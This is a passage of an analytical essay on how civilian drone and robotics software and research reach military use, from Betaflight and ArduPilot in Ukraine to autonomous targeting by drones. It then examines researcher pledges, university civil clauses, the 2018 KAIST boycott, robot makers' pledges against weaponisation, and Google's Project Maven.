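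$$u = K_P(\omega_{\text{cmd}} - \omega) + K_I \int (\omega_{\text{cmd}} - \omega)\,dt - K_D \frac{d\omega}{dt}$$

where $\omega_{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded speed of rotation, $\omega$ is the measured speed, and the three $K$ values set how strongly each part acts. Suppose that a pilot asks for a roll of 200 degrees per second and the drone is turning at 150. The first term pushes it to turn faster, in proportion to the missing 50. The second builds up if the error persists, for example because the battery sits off-centre. The last resists sudden changes, so the drone doesn't shoot past 200.

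Betaflight, free software for racers and hobbyists, works essentially this way on Swift. Swift's policy decides how the drone should turn, and Betaflight works out what the motors must do. Kaufmann and colleagues had to reproduce Betaflight's quirks in their simulator, such as the way it resets the second term when the pilot cuts the throttle.

ArduPilot can follow a planned route as well as keep a drone stable. A person normally plans and watches the flight on a laptop or tablet, using ground-control software that shows the drone on a map. ArduPilot also controls aeroplanes, helicopters, ground vehicles and submarines. Volunteers and paid programmers develop it together.

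### Open software in Ukraine

Righetti and Boulanin, citing a 2024 *Forbes* article, report that Ukrainian drone makers widely use Betaflight in explosive FPV drones. Russians use it too. In April 2026, www1.ru's *Domestic software for FPV drones created by Russian military* announced that Russian developers had worked with a military unit called "Hugin" to make a new program for setting up Betaflight drones. The developers planned to distribute it free, partly through closed army groups. The involvement of a named unit makes this unusually direct evidence of transfer from civilian to military use.

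ArduPilot's best-known military use was in Operation Spider Web in June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bombers far from the front. It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia* reports that the operation sent more than 100 smuggled FPV drones against four airbases. Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, recognised the software in the footage and wrote, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago," according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*.

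The code of conduct that ArduPilot (2018) adopted says the project's developers must not "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot". The maintainers can reject code from developers who break this rule, or ban them, but the rule does not apply to people who only download the software.

In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, an ArduPilot developer wrote that combatants had used the software as a weapon in numerous conflicts and that the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses. Another contributor said he was selective about whom he helped. In a second thread, *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, somebody asked about jamming in Ukraine, and someone replied on the project's behalf that it took no part in any war and would not discuss military matters.

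The US Naval Postgraduate School keeps a copy of ArduPilot's code on its own server. The school could want the code for teaching, research or weapons, so the copy shows only that a military institution has it.

Swiss academic research has contributed to everyday flight software as well as to the most advanced drone racing research. PX4, a rival to ArduPilot, came from a university laboratory at ETH Zurich. Auterion, a company built around PX4, acknowledged in a statement published by Swissinfo that people could use the open software for military purposes, and said the same was true of all dual-use technologies.

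Some military drones need no open software. Early in the war, both armies used ordinary camera drones from the Chinese company DJI, which cost about 2,000 Swiss francs each, to watch troops and direct mortar fire. DJI suspended sales in both countries. After a video seemed to show its FPV drones in a war zone, another Chinese manufacturer, iFlight (2023), said that it did not sell to countries at war. It later conceded that once products left its control, "we cannot influence their use".

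### Islamic State and the American military

Righetti and Boulanin write that for almost a decade armed groups such as Islamic State have used commercial drones with open software like QGround, a ground-control program, for warfare and terrorist attacks in the Middle East, and to get around no-fly zones. They cite a 2017 study of Islamic State's drones and a 2022 comparison of several armed groups. This kind of transfer needs little expertise. Islamic State had no aerospace industry, but it could use a program that hobbyists had already tested and documented.

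The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a set of free tools that let the separate programs in a robot, such as its camera software and its route planner, exchange data. ROS-M adapts it for American military robots. The United States could afford to write its own tools, so the main benefit is probably that its engineers already know ROS from university. ROS-M supports development work, but that is not evidence that a particular robot has used it in combat.

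Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, says it does not condone the use of its software in weapons, but that its permissive licences make this "difficult, if not impossible" to prevent (Robohub, *General purpose robots should not be weaponized*).

### How much the weapons do for themselves

"AI drone" can mean anything from a hobby quadcopter with a tracking camera to a weapon that finds and attacks targets on its own, so it helps to specify whether a person or the machine performs each part of an attack.

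| Function | What it involves | Who or what usually does it in Ukraine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stabilisation | Staying level and turning as commanded | Flight controller |
| Navigation | Reaching the right area | Pilot or autopilot |
| Final guidance | Hitting a target that someone has chosen | Pilot or onboard computer |
| Target selection | Choosing what to hit | A person, with rare exceptions |

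The main reason to automate more than a drone's stabilisation is jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming without more autonomy, because video and commands travel through a thin cable trailing behind the drone. They make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The National Guard is only one branch of the Ukrainian forces, but this shows that an army under heavy jamming may prefer a cable to more autonomy.

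Automated final guidance is now common as well. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which dozens of units use. A pilot flies it towards the enemy and selects a target, then the onboard computer locks on and flies the drone the last 500 metres. Its neural network learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles and flying objects.

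The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, used to make cameras that let owners watch their pets and throw them treats. He describes the Lupynis as closer to a calculator than to the Terminator. He has a commercial reason to play down the danger, but his technical point is plausible. Following a car in a video image is much easier than racing a champion through seven gates, and nothing in NPR's description involves reinforcement learning.

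### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Weapons that select their own targets have begun to appear. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Ukrainian investigators, operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and pick its exact target there, most likely propane tanks, but it hit a wall on the way and exploded (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

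The investigators found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, but no antennas, on the Molniyas that had attacked the city. As DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out, a missing antenna proves little, since a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without one. The computer isn't conclusive either, because an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, used the same module to navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. The strongest evidence is the unencrypted code, which Ukrainian officials say showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

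That evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Even if the Ukrainian account is right in every detail, whether the Molniya is an autonomous weapon system depends on what counts as its target. If the target was the gas station, people selected it and the drone only chose where to aim. If the target was a propane tank, the drone selected it, and the Molniya qualifies. The second reading fits better because nobody had picked out the object the drone was supposed to hit.

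Ukraine has run similar tests. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a manufacturer's statement about a single test roughly two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and killed two Russian soldiers. In late July 2026 Ukraine's former defence minister said that its forces were also trying out self-targeting systems in Crimea. Firstpost (2025) described a group of three Ukrainian drones that decided among themselves when and how to attack. That is evidence of coordination, but doesn't by itself show that the drones chose the target.

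### Is the most advanced research the most dangerous?

Mature flight software has so far mattered far more in combat than racing research. There is direct evidence that weapons have used Betaflight and ArduPilot, but none that they have used Swift or its successors. Righetti and Boulanin's argument about maturity explains why. A drone that carries explosives has to stay level just as a racing drone does, so Betaflight needs almost no conversion. Swift would need a great deal, and most attacks don't require its skill of flying a known course at the limit of what the motors can do.

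No single open project was indispensable. PX4 can do much of what ArduPilot does, and DJI's closed software ran both armies' camera drones. But the Russian developers chose to build on Betaflight in 2026, despite obvious reasons to want their own software. Writing it from scratch would presumably have taken more work than it was worth.

The comparison also leaves out image recognition, the technology behind the most worrying weapons. The Molniya's ability to recognise a propane tank came from this field, another largely civilian one, and not from drone racing or flight control. It ran on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Swift carried an older computer from the same Nvidia range, but that is no evidence of a transfer from Zurich, because Nvidia sells these computers to students and start-ups in many countries and resellers offer them widely.

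Image recognition was frontier research not long ago. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network pioneer who works in Lugano, told Swissinfo he knew that armed forces had used his group's methods to help drones hit selected targets. Advanced research can therefore become dangerous after others have made it cheap and reliable, when it no longer looks advanced.

The absence of racing research from the battlefield is less reassuring given how new the research is. ArduPilot was about 18 years old when drones running it attacked Russian bombers, while Swift's paper is three years old. Racing research would also be harder to detect, because investigators can recognise a familiar program in a captured drone or in video, but not what an engineer learned in a previous job. If Anduril hires the winner of its race, that person's methods could reach a weapon without any public record.

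## Pledges by researchers and universities

Scaramuzza, the Zurich drone researcher, condemns any military use of his work, but he has also taken DARPA money and publishes research that arms companies can read. Researchers who object to military work can promise very different things, so whether he is being consistent depends on what he has promised.

### Three promises

A researcher can promise not to build autonomous weapons, not to take military money, or not to do work that could have a military use. Here is how each promise applies to four invented projects:

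| Project | No autonomous weapons | No military money | No work with military uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking software, paid for by a science ministry | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Open research on agile drones, paid for by DARPA | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A mine-clearing robot, paid for by an army | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Unpaid help with a drone that picks its own targets | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

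A roboticist could hardly keep the promise in the last column, because an army can use almost any technology for movement, vision or navigation. The promise not to build autonomous weapons is much easier to keep, but it does little to stop militaries from using published research. Demis Hassabis and his company, Google DeepMind, both signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. Hassabis kept his promise and built no weapon, but the air-combat programs of Lockheed Martin and of Yang's team in Xi'an both drew on methods that DeepMind had published.

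### The 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge

In July 2015 Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales presented an open letter on AI weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, helped organise it. According to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015), more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed by the launch.

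The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", but its signatories promise nothing about their own work. The letter states that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons", which describes the field and does not commit any signatory. Somebody could sign the letter and then take a job on an autonomous weapon without breaking their word.

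The letter also has large exemptions. It excludes cruise missiles, and remotely piloted drones if humans make all the targeting decisions. It also covers only "offensive" weapons, so armed forces could still use any defensive technology they liked, according to an article that introduced the letter in The Conversation (2015). Since the letter doesn't define "offensive", a government could argue that a gun guarding its border is exempt even if it fires by itself.

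The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (July 2018) is more demanding. Its signatories promise to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons, with no exception for defence. At the launch, the Future of Life Institute (2018) counted more than 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries as signatories.

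The pledge covers only weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. A signatory could therefore write the guidance software for Ukraine's Lupynis drone without breaching it, because a pilot picks the target. The pledge also does not define "support". If the term included publishing a general method that weapon makers might later use, a large part of AI research would breach the pledge, which is unlikely to be what the signatories meant. The pledge has no inspections or penalties.

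Both texts are still open for signature. The letter had 20,171 signatures some time after its launch, about 15 percent of them from AI and robotics researchers (Future of Life Institute, 2015), and 34,378 by May 2026. The pledge had 5,218 by August 2026, roughly twice as many as at its launch eight years earlier. Governments have not agreed on the ban that both groups of signatories asked for.

### Civil clauses in Germany

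Some German universities have a *Zivilklausel*, or civil clause, which commits them to peaceful or civilian research. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986, as a voluntary commitment. *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* (Böhm, 2026) recounts that disputes about cooperation with arms companies kept recurring, so in 2015 the state wrote the clause into its higher education law. Henrike Müller, a Green politician, had proposed the change.

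On December 3, 2026, two opposition parties, the CDU and the FDP, announced that they wanted to abolish the clause in that law and would challenge it in court. Müller, now Bremen's science minister, also wants to abolish it.

Four universities in the state of Hesse had civil clauses in July 2026, according to n-tv's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* (2026). One of them, the University of Kassel, changed its clause in November. The old version committed research and teaching exclusively to peaceful aims and said that they should serve civilian purposes. Universität Kassel's *publik* (2026) prints the draft replacement that the university's senate debated in July. The draft commits the university to keeping the peace, avoiding war and strengthening democracy. It replaces the requirement of civilian purposes with a statement that researchers are aware of how hard it is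 to separate civilian from potentially military uses.

The senate postponed its vote and asked for more discussion. *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a press release from the staff group Zivile Uni Kassel, reports that 82 percent voted to keep the old clause in a student ballot and that hundreds of employees, including nearly 50 professors, signed a petition for it. The senate still voted for the change on November 4, according to dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026).

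In Universität Kassel's podcast *Zivilklausel*, Stephan Theobald, a professor of hydraulic engineering and member of the university's senate, said that a university's rules can appeal to researchers but can't forbid them a topic, because the German constitution protects academic freedom. He values this protection because it would also stop a minister from banning research on climate change. He also pointed to the problem of dual use, since the same thermal camera on a drone can find people lost in a forest or soldiers to attack.

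Stefan Stache, a trade union representative on the senate, replied in the staff group's press release that civilian goods have always had military uses and that the purpose of the research is what matters. His test works well for contracts, since the purpose is plain when an arms company pays a laboratory to improve a drone. It works less well for the thermal camera, whose developers may sincerely intend it for rescue teams while knowing that military buyers will want it too. A civil clause read in Stache's way forbids more than the 2018 pledge does, because it also covers a robot dog with a remotely fired rifle, which has a military purpose. But it would not have prevented military use of Zurich's walking software or Betaflight.

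If the old clause could never legally forbid anything, as Theobald argues, then removing it permits nothing new, and neither side had much reason to fight over it. They probably fought because, as he reports, people inside and outside the university took the clause for a ban. It could therefore discourage arms companies from asking, and researchers from accepting, without being enforceable. The opponents seem to have seen the weakness, because Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel* demands an elected ethics commission whose decisions would bind the university.

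### Five days in April: the KAIST boycott

KAIST, one of South Korea's leading universities, opened a joint research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems on February 20, 2018. Jun (2018) reported in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* that the two were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". KAIST would provide 25 researchers to work on a command system, navigation for an uncrewed submarine, aviation training, and object tracking.

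None of these is itself an autonomous weapon. Jun used the phrase "search for and eliminate targets without human control" to explain AI weapons in general, but the press release that ended the boycott, reproduced in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018), applies it to the centre's own work. The suspicion was still reasonable, because object tracking is useful for targeting and Hanwha's chief executive had talked of combining AI with existing weapons systems (Park, 2018, *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*).

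Walsh began asking KAIST for an explanation in early March, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a ban, sent similar questions to South Korea's foreign minister. Then, on April 4, Walsh released a letter in which Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018), *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, declared a boycott of "all collaborations with any part of KAIST". They would not visit, host its researchers or join its projects until its president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The organisers counted 56 signatories from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell. (The published list has 57 names, perhaps because the count left out Walsh.)

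Shin answered the next day, denying any "intention to engage in development of lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots" and promising that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Walsh at first said this left some questions unanswered. On April 9, in the week that governments met in Geneva to discuss such weapons, the signatories accepted the assurance and ended the boycott after five days (Times Higher Education, *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, 2018).

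The boycott worked quickly partly because its demand was easy to meet. Shin had to promise only that KAIST would not do something it said it had never planned, and he could do so alone, in a press statement. The boycott also threatened serious harm. It covered the whole institute, so chemists and computer scientists with no connection to Hanwha stood to lose visitors and joint projects. A research university depends on such exchanges, and the signatories included some of the best-known people in the field.

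Few military developers are as vulnerable to an academic boycott as a university is. Professors who refused to visit posed no threat to Hanwha itself. Norway's state investment fund had excluded the group on ethical grounds in 2008, and in 2018 a Hanwha Systems spokesman confirmed that the parent company produced cluster munitions. An academic boycott would affect a company even less if it neither published research nor hosted foreign researchers.

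KAIST kept nearly all of its military work after the boycott. Park reports that the university said it would continue its defence research and its work with Hanwha. In March it had signed a memorandum with the South Korean army on combat development. Shin's description of the centre's aims, as New Atlas quotes it, covers logistics, navigation and aviation training but not object tracking, the task closest to targeting. The signatories did not ask for an inspection to find out what had happened to the object-tracking project.

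KAIST has since taken on more military work. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology* describes a centre that opened in 2023 to help military vehicles navigate rough ground without a map and under jamming. One of its professors, Myung Hyun, had just won an international contest for walking robots, ahead of MIT. In October 2026 South Korea's defence ministry opened the first of five AI centres. KAIST is to support another, which will work on AI agents (Jhoo, 2026, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*).

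All of this is compatible with what Shin promised, and Walsh never asked for more. He told Times Higher Education that AI had legitimate military uses and called mine clearance "a perfect job for a robot". So the boycotters got what they demanded. It is unclear whether they prevented anything, because nobody has shown that the centre planned an autonomous weapon.

### Would someone else do the work?

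A common argument against refusing is that it makes no difference. Set out in full, it goes like this:

1. If a researcher refuses to do a piece of military work, someone else will do it.
2. The replacement will do it about as soon.
3. The replacement will do it about as well.
4. So the refusal changes nothing.

The first premise, that someone else would do the work, is often true. Eight teams competed in DARPA's AlphaDogfight, and if Heron Systems had stayed away, Lockheed's agent would probably have won with similar methods. The premise is less likely to hold where few people have the skill. Anduril runs a drone race to find such engineers, which it would probably not do if it could easily hire them through an advertisement. And if the replacement leaves another weapons project to take the job, that project loses an engineer.

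Even a likely replacement can leave a sizeable delay. Let $p$ be the chance that the employer finds somebody quickly, $d_1$ the delay if it does, and $d_2$ the delay if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{expected delay} = p\,d_1 + (1-p)\,d_2$$

Suppose an engineer refuses to work on a project, and there is an 80 percent chance of finding an equally good replacement within three months. Otherwise, the project slips by two years. The expected delay is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 24, or 7.2 months, and two-thirds of it comes from the unlikely case. Even if the engineer is right that "they'll probably find someone," it doesn't follow that refusing changes nothing.

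These numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce. Scaramuzza's remark that DARPA's grants sped up his work supports the same conclusion, though it concerns money rather than people. Drone racing gives a rough idea of the time involved. A Delft team's drone beat human pilots in Abu Dhabi less than two years after the Zurich group published its paper on Swift. The Delft team could read that paper and would presumably have taken longer without it.

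Publishing a method makes the researchers who know it much easier to replace, as the quick copies of Katz's actuator show. A researcher who refuses a weapons job but publishes the method it requires therefore helps the employer find a substitute. This is a weakness of the pledge not to build autonomous weapons, at least for those who make it to slow the development of such weapons.

The third premise can fail in two ways. The replacement may be less able, in which case refusing weakens the weapon. More worryingly, the replacement may be just as able but less careful. If everyone with scruples stays away, the people who remain will be the least inclined to delay a test or report a fault.

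The argument also treats each refusal as if it affected only one job. Any single signatory of the KAIST letter could have reasoned, correctly, that the institute would find other visitors, but together the signatories got an answer within a day. Each member of a group can be replaceable even when the group as a whole is not. A public refusal may also make it harder to recruit people for that kind of work, as staff protests at technology companies have tried to do, and the 2018 pledge openly states the aim of stigmatising an arms race in these weapons.

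Evidence that pledges create such a stigma is thin. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Campaigners hoped for this attitude, but people may well have held it without hearing of any pledge. Respondents who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were not much less favourable to the other uses, so the stigma, whatever its source, doesn't seem to extend to military robotics in general.

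Some reasons for refusing don't depend on consequences. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. If he declines, a more zealous man will take it. The premises of the replaceability argument all hold, and refusing makes the outcome slightly worse. Williams thought George could still have good reason to decline, because he is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for other people's. People who accept this think that taking part in a wrong makes you complicit even if it would have happened anyway, just as a hired killer is guilty even if his client could have hired someone else.

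Complicity comes in degrees. An engineer who trains a drone to recognise people as targets is close to the killing and knows what the work is for, while the inventor of a general learning algorithm is one of thousands of remote contributors. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who signed the KAIST letter, is somewhere in between. He knows that armed forces have used his group's methods in drones, but he did not build the weapons. The charge of complicity also depends on the premise that the work is wrong, which many people would dispute when the weapon defends a country under attack.

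### A duty to contribute

The case for researchers doing military work can start with Ukraine. If Ukrainians are right to defend themselves, somebody has to make their weapons, and a roboticist who lives under an army's protection needs a good reason to leave that to others. Autonomy has defensive value there because it can help weapons keep working when their signals are jammed. In South Korea, the pool of conscripts is shrinking, and Jhoo reports that the defence ministry wants robots to clear mines and dispose of bombs.

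If researchers refuse military work mainly in countries where they are free to, democracies may also lose skills that their opponents keep. A university clause in Kassel does not restrain the Russian developers who built on Betaflight or the Chinese units that exercise with armed robots. Another argument against abstaining is that somebody will write the software that determines when a weapon must not fire, and it should be a person who worries about civilians.

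I find no convincing reply to this argument that would save the broadest pledge, because a roboticist who avoided everything with a military use would also have to give up work on mine clearance and air defence.

 

Narrower pledges are easier to reconcile with a duty to help defend a country, because that duty does not require building weapons that choose their own targets. Signatories of the 2018 pledge can work on demining, navigation under jamming, or guidance towards a target that a pilot has picked, which cover most of what Ukrainian forces now use. Controlling drones through fibre-optic cables also reduces the need for autonomy.

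Open research is also a poor way to help one side, since both armies in Ukraine fly drones with the open-source software Betaflight. A researcher who wants to strengthen democracies specifically would have to work in secret or for a defence company. Even if researchers had a duty to do that, it would give a university little reason to change its rules on research it intends to publish. Researchers outside democracies have refused too. The KAIST signatories included Zhi-Hua Zhou of Nanjing University, although one name is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general.

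Some researchers join weapons projects because they believe careful people make weapons safer. Whether they do depends on their authority. An engineer who can stop a release may prevent deaths, but if engineers can only object, their presence just makes the project look more responsible. Researchers who join for this reason would benefit from agreeing beforehand on what they can veto.

The duty to contribute is also in tension with the replaceability argument, though people who favour military research may be tempted to use both. If somebody else would do the job as soon and as well, the country doesn't need this particular researcher. If it does need her, her refusal would make a difference, and she can't excuse the work by saying it would have happened anyway.

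The case for a duty is therefore strongest for people with rare skills whose own country is under attack, and much weaker for a gait researcher in a country at peace. Such a duty would become harder to reconcile with the 2018 pledge if jamming prevented pilots from choosing targets and cable-controlled drones could not reach them. A defender would then have to choose between weapons that select their own targets and no drones at all, and signatories would have to decide whether they had meant the pledge to apply in that situation.

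## Company promises not to arm robots

A company that sells robots has more control over their use than a researcher who publishes a method. It can refuse a customer, write conditions into the sale and sometimes disable a robot later. In October 2022, six robotics companies promised to use some of this control to keep weapons off their robots. Chinese state television has since shown a robot made by Unitree, one of the six, carrying a rifle.

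The other five were Boston Dynamics, maker of the robot dog Spot; Agility Robotics, maker of the humanoid Digit; ANYbotics, the Swiss maker of ANYmal; Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of wheeled robots for researchers; and Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS. In their letter, which Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) printed in full, the companies complain of recent "makeshift efforts" to arm commercial robots. Military Times (2022) mentions a July 2022 video, from before Unitree signed, of one of the company's quadrupeds firing a weapon.

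### What the letter promises

The companies pledge that they "will not weaponize" their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" and "will not support others to do so". They never define a general-purpose robot. The closest they come is describing the robots that worry them as "remotely or autonomously operated", "widely available to the public" and able to reach places where people live and work.

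Unitree's cheap Go2 easily fits this description. Spot costs far more but is also sold on the open market. A robot dog that a company designs for one army and sells only to that army probably doesn't fit, even if it has the same legs and motors as a civilian model. *Robotics industry takes a stand*, a commentary from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, points out that the signatories could still work with armies or police forces on other kinds of robot.

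The pledge closes part of this gap because it also covers "the software we develop that enables advanced robotics", on any kind of machine. A signatory would therefore break the pledge if it built a military robot that carried a gun and used the company's civilian walking software. Open Robotics makes software, not robots, so this clause is nearly all of what it promised. But anyone can download its software, ROS, and American military robots already have their own version. Open Robotics can keep its promise only if "support" in the pledge doesn't include publishing a tool that anyone may use.

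"Support" is the vaguest word in the letter. It must cover designing a gun mount for a customer, but it is less clear whether it covers selling spare batteries to a customer who has already armed a robot.

The promise to check customers is weaker, because the companies will review customers' intended applications only "when possible" and don't specify who will do this or what would lead them to refuse a sale. They also pledge to "explore" technical features that could reduce the risk, but a company could keep that pledge without building any.

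In the letter, the companies add that they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. Here they are declining to criticise other people's weapons, such as the armed drones that many armies already had in 2022. Arming a robot dog for a government would still break the main pledge, which has no exception for any kind of customer.

The signatories also ask more of others than they themselves promise. They call on everyone in robotics not to "build, authorize, support, or enable" the attachment of weapons. On a strict reading, a manufacturer enables this just by putting standard mounting points on a robot's back.

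### What a maker can enforce

Boston Dynamics has published unusually detailed rules. When it began selling Spot online in 2020, buyers had to agree not to arm the robot, according to CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot'*. The December 2025 version of its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* bars customers from using the robot to harm or intimidate people or animals, "as a weapon, or to enable any weapon".

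A customer who breaks this rule loses the warranty and the software licence, and Boston Dynamics may disable some or all of the robot's functions. The customer also has to cover the company's costs if the robot injures somebody, and loses the protection of a clause that rules out claims for indirect losses. These penalties would worry a factory or a police department. Under the terms, before American police forces receive Spot, they must also publish a policy on its use, which should cover weapons, but armies don't have to.

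Boston Dynamics screens buyers before a sale. Vice reports that the company compares purchase requests with the US government's denied persons list, which names people barred from receiving American exports. The company also asks customers what they want the robot for. Michael Perry, then its vice president for business development, said in Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot* that he had turned down a "pretty lucrative" sale to a haunted house that wanted Spot to frighten visitors. This is decent evidence that the company will give up money for its rules. But the haunted house disclosed its plan, and a buyer who wanted to arm a robot could claim to need it for inspecting a warehouse.

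Unitree would find such checks harder because it sells cheap robots in large numbers, some of them through Amazon. The main obstacle is that a distributor may know the final customer when the manufacturer doesn't. Labour is a smaller problem. If a check took half an hour per robot, checking the roughly 18,000 quadrupeds that Unitree sold in 2025 would have taken 9,000 hours, or about a year's work for five full-time employees.

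Perry said in 2021 that Boston Dynamics had no switch that could remotely stop a Spot at once. The company could revoke the licence attached to a robot's serial number, which would cut the robot off from the server that provides its periodic updates, but an army might never connect its robots to that server. The 2025 terms give the company a legal right to disable a robot, but this doesn't prove that it can disable one that stays offline. The terms also let the company use data that the robot records, but only for customer support and product improvement, and they don't mention looking for weapons.

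Resale weakens all of these measures. The contract binds only the first buyer, who owns the hardware from delivery. The terms allow a university that bought at a discount to sell its robot to a non-academic buyer after two years, and they don't require the seller to pass on the weapons ban, so the second owner has promised nothing. Boston Dynamics still has some leverage over that owner, because the software licence is not transferable and Spot can't walk without software. The company could refuse updates or sue for copyright infringement. That might deter a business in Massachusetts, where the terms require any lawsuit to be brought, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign army or a militia, and the company may never find out who has the robot.

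### The paintball gun

In February 2021 the Brooklyn art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and let strangers on the internet drive it around a gallery. MSCHF had approached Boston Dynamics about the plan months earlier, and Perry had suggested that the robot paint pictures instead. According to MSCHF's account in The Art Newspaper, the company offered the collective two more robots for free if it removed the gun.

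Boston Dynamics publicly condemned the project and considered legal action, but Perry said it was "unclear" whether a paintball gun broke the terms. The event went ahead and, according to The Conversation, ended with Spot malfunctioning. The malfunction is not evidence that the company disabled the robot.

The company didn't prevent the event even though it knew the customer, the robot and the date, and the customer was in the same country and wanted publicity. An army that bought through an intermediary and kept quiet would be much harder to stop.

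Boston Dynamics' ban on arming its robots has worked with a cooperative customer. When cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, used a Spot robot in a practice raid, they first thought of mounting a weapon on its back, but the Modern War Institute reports that they could not do this in the study because of the company's policy. An academy that wants to keep working with a manufacturer has good reason to follow its rules, even if nobody could physically enforce them.

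### Three tests of the wording

The footage of Unitree's armed robot on Chinese state television, which Martina reported, doesn't show who armed it. US Marines put a rocket launcher on a Unitree Go1 in 2023 without any sign of help from the company, and Chinese army engineers could presumably do the same. So the broadcast alone doesn't show that Unitree broke its main pledge. The company broke it if its engineers fitted the mount, but not if the army bought the robot from a distributor without Unitree's knowledge. A contract, a repair record or messages between Unitree and the army unit could settle the question.

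North University of China's 2022 purchase of a robot for weapons research makes Unitree's promise to check customers look more doubtful. If Unitree sold the robot after signing the letter that October, and could have read the stated purpose, it did not review the customer carefully. The date of the sale and the name of the seller would show whether Unitree had the chance to do so. Sales to universities with defence licences are also hard to reconcile with Unitree's broader claim that it does no business with military-affiliated parties, even if they comply with the letter.

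If a customer adds a weapon without permission, as MSCHF did before the letter existed, the customer may have broken the contract, but the manufacturer has neither weaponized the robot nor supported anyone who did. If the manufacturer learns about the weapon and keeps repairing or updating the robot, it is then supporting the customer who armed it. Showing this requires the date the company found out and its service records from then on, which usually only the company has. The wording therefore gives a manufacturer some reason not to look closely at how customers use its robots, since it breaks the promise only if it knows about the weapon.

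A signatory can sell unarmed robots to an army without breaking the letter's promise. Boston Dynamics commits on its policy page to working with "military or government agencies" that protect the public (Boston Dynamics). Cases are harder to judge when an unarmed robot helps someone use a weapon. The company's terms of sale are stricter than the letter on this point, because they also forbid customers to "enable" a weapon.

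| Army's use of an unarmed Spot | 2022 letter | Terms of sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspecting an unexploded bomb | Allowed | Allowed |
| Carrying food to a guard post | Allowed | Allowed |
| Carrying ammunition | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Finding targets for a mortar crew | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |

An outsider would have to know what the robot carried and who received its video to tell the last two rows from the first two, and a sales record doesn't include either.

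### How Google dropped its weapons clause

Companies can withdraw their promises, as Google did with its best-known promise about weapons after less than seven years. In 2017 Google had begun helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter that opened, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked for a policy that the company would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned.

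That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas. The ban was much narrower than the staff had asked for, and it is debatable whether it would have covered Maven itself, since software that labels objects in a video can be used for surveillance as well as for an attack. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

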